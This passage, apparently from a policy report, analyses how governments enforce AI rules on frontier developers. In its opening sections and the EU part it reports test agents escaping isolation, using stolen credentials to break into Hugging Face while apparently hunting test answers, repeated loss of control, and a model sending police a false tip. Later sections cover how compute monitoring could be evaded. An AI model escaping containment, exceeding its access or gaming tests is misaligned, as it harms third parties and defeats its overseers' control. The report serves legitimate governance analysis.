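A much larger test of enforcement came in July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models were working as agents, meaning they could carry out long tasks with little human direction. Hundreds of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

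*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and had apparently been looking for the answers to their test.

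OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. So neither OpenAI's monitoring nor any regulator detected the attack, and the public might never have heard of it if the agents had attacked only OpenAI's computers.

State officials moved fairly quickly once they knew. Fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve evidence by 4 August, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November.

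California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its title page, neither of them written for AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under this law, Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people. The company had assured them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but the complaint alleges that it ignored signs that agents were escaping and broke its own internal policies.

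The other is California's law on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta claims that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is the bolder of the two arguments, because it would make a company liable for how it develops models, even if it never sells them. If a judge accepts it and orders OpenAI to test differently, the order would be a binding limit on AI development that no American legislature has passed.

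It is far from certain that a judge will. Bonta lists other intrusions, including one into a foreign government's health database, but much of the alleged nuisance is still only a risk of worse attacks. OpenAI could reasonably argue that courts are poorly suited to setting technical standards for a whole industry.

California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. It would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under S.B. 53, but courts can count violations generously. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties under the same law and a related one on false advertising. The total was that high, at only $1,250 per violation, because the company had put misleading information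 in so many separate communications. OpenAI has so many users that it could face large penalties if judges count its safety claims in the same way.

The state's main case against a frontier developer isn't built around its frontier AI law, S.B. 53, likely in part because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it injures someone, but nobody reported injuries at Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each of these points. S.B. 53 may still come into the case, since breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

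According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If most of the others did no outside harm, the company may have had no legal duty to report them under the same definition. Regulators would learn rather little about where the danger lies from a reporting law that misses two thirds of such incidents.

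The complaint alleges that investigators also struggled to get information through subpoenas, which OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes the complaint's general picture. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

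He has a point about the other labs. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. But sharing a problem with other labs doesn't excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about how well it was handling that problem.

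State lawyers have other ways of putting pressure on developers. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in a coordinated action, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares to earlier claims against Meta. Those suits are about ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children, so they have little to do with how OpenAI trains models.

A year earlier, Bonta had used his power over charities when OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, wanted to restructure. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he obtained safety concessions and a promise that the company would stay in California. This may have been the most effective intervention because OpenAI needed his consent, but few developers will ever need it in the same way.

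### State laws and Washington

The federal government could also end state enforcement. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the order as relying on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Developers still have to obey the law until federal lawyers persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

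Congress could override the state laws directly. When its members considered doing so in a defence bill in November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to object, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The Senate draft described earlier would have given the federal government the power to block unsafe models in exchange for overriding state laws.

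If the federal government overrides state AI laws, the effect on enforcement depends on what replaces them. A federal agency with technical staff and access to classified intelligence would probably enforce rules better than three states with small offices and similar but separate deadlines. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would abolish the only binding duties on frontier developers in the country.

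Congress hasn't made safety reviews mandatory either. On 29 September 2026, one senator's objection blocked a Senate bill that would have done so. Supporters were trying to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, so the objection is little evidence of how a full vote would have gone. But supporters of a mandate will need time on the Senate floor, the House's agreement and a president willing to sign. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

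Developers can challenge state laws too. Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, sued in December 2025 to stop California from making companies disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". This argument is weaker against S.B. 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. These redactions also make the documents harder to check.

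### Promises without penalties

On the day the Senate bill failed, Trump and the heads of six companies announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the voluntary accord described earlier. Its signatories promise to accept audits and board oversight, monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and give oversight staff enough power to stop the models from hacking other systems.

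The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to inspect such complex models. Duball noticed that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, out of his list of agencies that would catch wrongdoers. The omission matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which may include a company that announces a safety practice and doesn't follow it.

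In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank Cato, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. A better argument for the accord is that audits all the companies can trust might achieve a good deal without fines, if the companies are in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do.

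Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagrees. He told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' decisions. If he is right about those incentives, a company that is falling behind will abandon the accord when it matters most, and nobody can punish the company.

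The companies have kept some such promises and broken others. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which covered areas such as testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded the companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric for each commitment.

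OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average score was only a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, which isn't quite the same as compliance. A company may guard its weights well and, sensibly, say little about how. The high score is also open to doubt. OpenAI scored highest for its public record, and a year later California accused it of making untrue public claims about safety. Wang and colleagues could not have learned from the company's website whether its claims were true. The auditors that the signatories have now agreed to hire could look inside the companies, if the companies let them, and would be a real improvement on 2023 even without a penalty.

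### China's checks before release

China's main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Anyone who offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must first pass a security assessment and register the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the regulator treats registration much like a licence. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

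The assessment follows technical requirements published in 2024. A developer must sample at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent of them must be free of illegal or harmful content. It must also keep a bank of test questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. To stop developers from passing with a model that refuses everything, the requirements include a second bank of questions, on subjects such as Chinese politics and history, of which the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

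Chinese regulators enforce these rules. In 2024 local officials in Chongqing ordered a company to stop offering access to ChatGPT without the required assessment. The Cyberspace Administration reported that in the first stage of a 2025 national campaign against AI misuse, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Those are the regulator's own figures, and we can't infer from the removal of thousands of small apps how it would treat a national champion such as ByteDance or Huawei. Still, no American regulator has enforced an AI-specific rule on anything like this scale.

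The rules restrict the release of AI far more than its development. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures* exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The training data requirements affect how developers build a model only if they intend to put it into a public service. A laboratory could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without registering anything. If its agents then escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did, China's ordinary laws against hacking might apply, but the registration rules would have done nothing to prevent the escape.

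The assessment also focuses mostly on the text a model produces. The Chinese government has a strong reason of its own to check this, because it wants to maintain political control. In the inspection game, this means it places a high value, b, on catching violators. Officials may care less about whether a model can evade its developer's controls, and a regulator that is good at finding forbidden sentences may have few people who can test for that.

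The Chinese government may soon regulate more AI development. On 3 November 2026, the national economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). A life cycle normally includes training, so such standards could cover the development that the *Interim Measures* exempt. But the State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and no such law followed.

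## Can a government enforce its rules on developers based abroad?

Of the twelve developers that Epoch AI lists as having trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, only France's Mistral has its headquarters in the European Union. The EU therefore can't enforce most of its AI rules the way California can, by taking a local company to a local court. But it controls access to about 450 million consumers, and the AI Act imposes duties on companies in San Francisco and Hangzhou as a condition of that access.

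### How the AI Act reaches a foreign company

The duties start when a company places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Under the Act, this means supplying the model there for the first time as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays for it. Selling access online and offering the weights for download both count. The duties apply wherever the company has its offices or data centres.

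A company outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation, answers the Commission's questions, and has to resign and explain why if the developer seems to be breaking the rules. This gives officials a contact inside the EU, but fines under the Act apply to the developer, so officials can't simply collect the money from the representative. Developers of open-source models below the upper compute threshold don't need a representative.

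The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with requests for documents. The table lists the powers and the fines that back them.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
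| 92 | Evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code | None |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The €15 million figure exceeds 3 per cent of turnover for any developer with sales below €500 million, so a start-up with sales of €50 million could lose 30 per cent of a year's revenue.

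The Commission has fewer investigative powers than this list suggests. Orrick (2024) noted that the AI Act, unlike the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms, doesn't directly empower the Commission to interview people or carry out inspections. It can do so only when it acts as a market surveillance authority, as it may for a product like ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the application. Even then, its officials have no right to enter a building in California. According to the law firm CMS, proposed procedural rules for evaluations would give the Commission broad access to models and give developers structured rights of defence.

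### The first four months

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office relied on informal talks with developers. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). These models include Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1, so for now the Commission can do little about some of the most widely copied open-weight models.

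Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He found officials very cooperative before August, but writes that they now expect companies to have their documents ready.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had picked developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

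The Commission did not name the companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying they were spread across the world, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, placed them in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to a case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. These requests cover the same topics as the August letters, so they may be the same ones. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient, but *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, notes that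 nobody has yet found either company in violation.

A company that ignores a request will get another, and can then be fined for not answering. This part of the law should work fairly well against large foreign companies, because answering takes little effort and a refusal is easy to prove. Proving that an answer is true is much harder.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each company questioned in August. The EU was already expanding the AI Office (Fortune, 2026) and has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

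The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. In terms of the inspection game, these reduce the effort needed to find a violation, and they work across borders. An engineer in San Francisco can report a false statement to Brussels as easily as one in Paris can, although EU law would probably do little to protect the engineer in San Francisco from being fired.

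The AI Office needs the information. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI had failed to submit a report required by the Act after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The AI Office had no power to fine anyone in May. It does now, and a similar failure would be a good test of whether it is willing to use that power.

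So far the Commission has mostly issued warnings. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics in Europe complain about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

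Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never fine anyone. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine of €120 million. At that speed, the Commission would penalise AI developers for models they had already replaced. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin made a similar point to Soares, saying that a developer threatened with a market restriction can answer that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

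### Developers that did not sign the Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the voluntary Code of Practice, according to Tech Policy Press. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developers.

Developers that refuse to sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's duties. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned that they might receive more requests for information and access than signatories. Consistent with this, Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers had received no questions in August after months of close dialogue with the Commission. But since the recipients are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they included Meta or any Chinese company. No public evidence shows that the Commission has treated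 Chinese developers more harshly or more gently than American ones.

Chinese model developers have also stayed out of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed it, and that Lenovo was the only Chinese company named. According to the article, if Chinese developers sign EU codes and expand in Europe, their own government may restrict the export of their best weights, but if they don't, they face higher compliance costs and have no say in how the rules develop.

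The EU has a dilemma too. If the Commission blocked a Chinese model, some of the strongest complaints would come from Europeans, because their companies increasingly want these models. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into its product management software, and Huxiu reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent by switching to DeepSeek. Many European companies also became nervous about American suppliers after the US export directive of June 2026 briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide.

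### Large sales, no assets, and open weights

The Commission's power over a foreign company depends heavily on what the company has in Europe. If the earlier hypothetical developer, with worldwide sales of €40 billion, makes a fifth of them in the EU, its EU sales are €8 billion a year. The largest possible fine is €1.2 billion, but the company would lose that much in sales in less than two months if the Commission ordered it to withdraw its models. Such a company will answer letters, appoint a representative and probably pay its fines.

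The main obstacle to enforcement against large American companies is political. The Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules, especially after the European Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the EU's law on digital markets, and Trump has threatened tariffs. This makes every decision against an American developer politically riskier, even legally simple ones. Still, the Commission announced the Google fine despite the pressure, and Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its AI rules.

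A developer with no assets in the EU can ignore a fine much more easily. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition system from photographs it collected online. Data protection authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the Dutch decision unenforceable. That claim has some basis, because courts in one country generally won't collect penalties for another country's government.

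When regulators can't reach a foreign developer, they can turn to companies they do have power over. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, and a day later the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Regulators can press Apple and Google to remove an app because both companies have far more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek does. The European Commission could put similar pressure on cloud companies that host a model for European customers. These measures would keep most ordinary users away from a foreign service, but they would not make the developer pay a fine or change how it trains its next model.

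None of this works once people have downloaded a model's weights. Suppose the Commission orders a Chinese developer to withdraw an open-weight model. The developer could take the model off its website, and Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, would probably remove its copy. But Siemens or a student in Lisbon could keep running the model on their own computers, and anyone outside the EU could put it back online. A product recall normally relies on the maker knowing who bought the product, and nobody has a list of who has downloaded a model's weights.

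European companies that use such a model are easier to reach. The Act's transparency duties for AI systems, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, have no open-source exemption. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or four months on 3,000 H100s. Removing a model's safeguards with a few hours of fine-tuning uses far less compute than this.

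National authorities have to do much of the supervision of companies that use AI, and many started late. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. The deadline was August 2025.

### Models used only inside a company

Suppose an American developer trains a very capable model, uses it for its own research and never offers it to anyone else. The model isn't on the EU market, so the Act's duties on models almost certainly don't apply. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release.

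The Commission reads its powers more broadly when a developer does sell in Europe. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This makes sense for a model that eventually goes on sale, because the developer can hardly wait until then to secure the weights or test for dangerous abilities. But during training, outsiders can't be sure that the company will release the model. A company could also keep its most dangerous model for internal use and sell a weaker one derived from it.

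The incidents of summer 2026 fall between the two cases, because models still in testing damaged systems that Europeans use. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An anonymous Commission official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

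Scannell probably has the better reading of the text. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market". A company whose agents escape hasn't supplied anything to anyone. The Act does cover deliberate tests in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape isn't obviously such a test. According to one of the Act's recitals, which help judges interpret it, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could rely on that, though recitals can't create duties that the articles leave out.

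Even if the Commission wins this argument in court, it will be able to act against the company only after the escape, though it can ask questions earlier. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model*, the Commission sought information about the systemic risks of Claude Mythos before its launch. Anthropic had good reason to cooperate because it sells other models in Europe, but a foreign laboratory with no European business would lack that reason.

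### The Brussels effect

A government's rules can also spread abroad without any enforcement there. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, called this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article of that name. Companies follow EU rules everywhere when the EU market is too valuable to give up and making one product is cheaper than making two. Siegmann and Anderljung, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), judged the effect likely for parts of the AI Act, then still a draft.

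The argument comes down to three costs. Let W be the cost of following an EU rule worldwide, E the cost of following it only in the EU, and D the cost of maintaining a separate European version. A company that stays in the EU will follow the rule worldwide if

W < E + D.

When a rule covers training, making a separate version of a model for the EU can be very expensive. If a required precaution adds €100 million to a €500 million training run, a developer will train one model with the precaution for all its customers rather than pay another €500 million to train a second model without it. When a rule covers what users see, such as a required warning, a developer can apply it to EU users alone at almost no cost. The Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, should therefore be stronger for mandates on development than for most consumer rules.

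But the company will stay in the EU only if the cheaper way of complying costs less than its European profits. Suppose the developer with €40 billion in sales earns €10 billion in profit, €2 billion of it in the EU. It would readily accept the €100 million precaution. If a limit on training let rivals overtake it and cost it a quarter of its worldwide profit, or €2.5 billion, it would earn more by leaving. The EU can use market access to enforce cheap or moderately expensive rules, but the strictest rules could easily cost a leading developer more than the European market is worth.

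During a dispute with Italy in 2023, OpenAI made some changes worldwide and others only locally. In March, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Days before restoring the service, it gave users worldwide an option to keep their conversations out of training. But it introduced an age check only in Italy, and a form for objecting to the use of personal data only in Europe. OpenAI may have made the worldwide change partly because business customers also wanted more privacy.

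The EU's Code of Practice is weaker evidence than it looks that a government can change how developers abroad behave. Its signatories have promised to assess their most capable models for systemic risks, and because they sell much the same models everywhere, people outside Europe benefit too. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already testing for dangerous capabilities before the Code existed. It may have made their tests more thorough or harder to abandon.

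Other governments have written their own rules rather than simply copying the Act. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) describes China's labelling rules and South Korea's AI Basic Act as distinct approaches, which add to the rules an international company has to follow.

### Companies that stay away or arrive late

Companies can also respond to strict rules by moving to a more permissive country, which is called regulatory arbitrage, or by delaying or withholding products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months later than in the United States and Britain, because Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming the EU's law on digital markets. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU, citing an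 unpredictable regulatory environment, and its licence for Llama 4 does not grant rights to the model to companies based there.

These companies were worried mainly about privacy and competition law, not the AI Act's duties on models. The older laws had already led to large fines. The cases still show that withholding a product is a realistic option even for very large companies. But Google and Apple both eventually released theirs, after changes or further talks, so they evidently thought the European market was worth the extra effort.

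Cases of developers moving abroad are much harder to find. Völkerrechtsblog warns that companies may settle in permissive countries and reach stricter markets through intermediaries, but gives no example from AI. No frontier developer is known to have left the EU because of the AI Act. Moving wouldn't help much anyway, because the Act's duties depend on where a company supplies its model, so it would have to give up European customers to escape them.

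A company that withholds a model from Europe is obeying the law, and for some purposes that is enough. Keeping a badly labelled chatbot out of the EU, for example, protects people there from it. But it isn't enough for rules against catastrophic risks, because a model that Europeans can't buy can still attack their computers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

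## Can a regulator tell who is training large AI models?

Outsiders often have no evidence that a model exists until its developer releases it, and current laws rely on developers to report how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such reports.

### Why regulators count chips

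Developers train models with data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone who has them can copy them and send them abroad. Computing power is easier to control because it depends on chips, which have to be made in a factory, and running thousands of them takes a building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Girish Sastry and colleagues first made this argument in full in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Ansari's summary, computing power can be detected and measured, and governments can keep people from getting it by restricting who may buy chips.

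Very few companies supply the key parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

At the speed assumed earlier for large training runs, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an H100 would need

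10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million days

to reach 10^26 FLOP by itself. A developer that wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 of them. The table assumes about one kilowatt of electricity for each chip and the equipment around it.

| Training compute | Chip-days | H100s for a 100-day run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 290 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU upper threshold) | 290,000 | 2,900 | 3 megawatts |
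| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Newer chips also do more work each, so analysts usually count in H100-equivalents. One treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Finding 290 chips is much harder than finding 29,000, and finding 16 is harder still.

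### Finding data centres from outside

A regulator can use satellite images and electricity records to look for large AI data centres without the developer's cooperation. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and removing that much heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, about 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a whole row of them stands out in satellite images.

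Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. A site with 1,000 H100s can often use air-cooled chillers like those on other commercial buildings, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that this estimate rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

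That allows a lot of training, because a site with 10,000 H100s would pass the EU's upper threshold in 29 days and California's in 290 days.

Electricity companies know their largest customers, and only an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and a 0.1-megawatt load looks much like those of millions of ordinary commercial customers. A regulator could check the large sites one by one, but it would struggle to identify a training run of 10^24 FLOP from electricity bills.

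Even when a regulator finds a site, neither source shows which customer is using it or what for. A data centre with 30,000 H100s might be training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one.

### Chip registers and compute providers

A chip register would give every AI chip a number and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. New chips would be easier to register than existing ones because few factories make them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would be hard to hide in one place because they would draw about as much power as a large city. A more realistic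 worry is that someone could hide a few thousand in an ordinary warehouse.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites may be able to train one model together. But a chip register only records where chips are supposed to be, so it doesn't show where smuggled chips are.

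Compute providers already record, for billing and maintenance, how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed that providers should also check who their customers are, report large training runs to the government and cut off customers who break the rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already called for American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

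A provider can do much of this without looking at a customer's code. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, so a provider could alert the regulator when a customer has used, say, a tenth of that. Software can also help separate training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, although none of the users in that dataset were trying to disguise their work.

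A customer that wants to hide can rent from several providers, perhaps through different companies, and stay below the alert level at each. Providers could catch this by pooling their records, but competitors and foreign governments may refuse to share them. A bigger gap is that some of the most important developers own their chips. Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in their own data centres, so a provider's report would come from the developer itself.

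### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could start doing this immediately if they agreed on access, and that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. But inspectors can't tell by looking at a rack of chips what program is running on it. They can ask for the operator's logs, but the operator could have falsified them. Inspections also take a lot of labour, so visits may be infrequent, and an inspector who comes twice a year could easily miss a three-month training run.

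Employees know what they are working on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 18 per cent when 20 people know and 87 per cent when 200 know. Whistleblowing should therefore work best for the largest runs, which are also the easiest to find in other ways. The calculation assumes that people decide independently. A government running a secret project can choose loyal staff and threaten them with prison, which would greatly lower the chance of a report.

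### Legal limits on monitoring

The law also restricts what regulators may collect. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as individuals against unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let the police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A law that let officials read a compute provider's customer records on demand would probably have the same problem. The Court allows surprise inspections more readily in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but computing isn't one of them.

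Reporting duties have stronger legal support. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions, and a duty to report large training runs would be similar. But the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that sell computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process or the customer's consent. Congress might have to write an exception before these companies could report routinely.

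A regulator has no right to enter a data centre in another country, or attach a meter to it, unless that country's government agrees. Inspections and meters reveal the most about a training run, so the best evidence depends on the cooperation of the governments that other countries most want to check.

### Measuring power use

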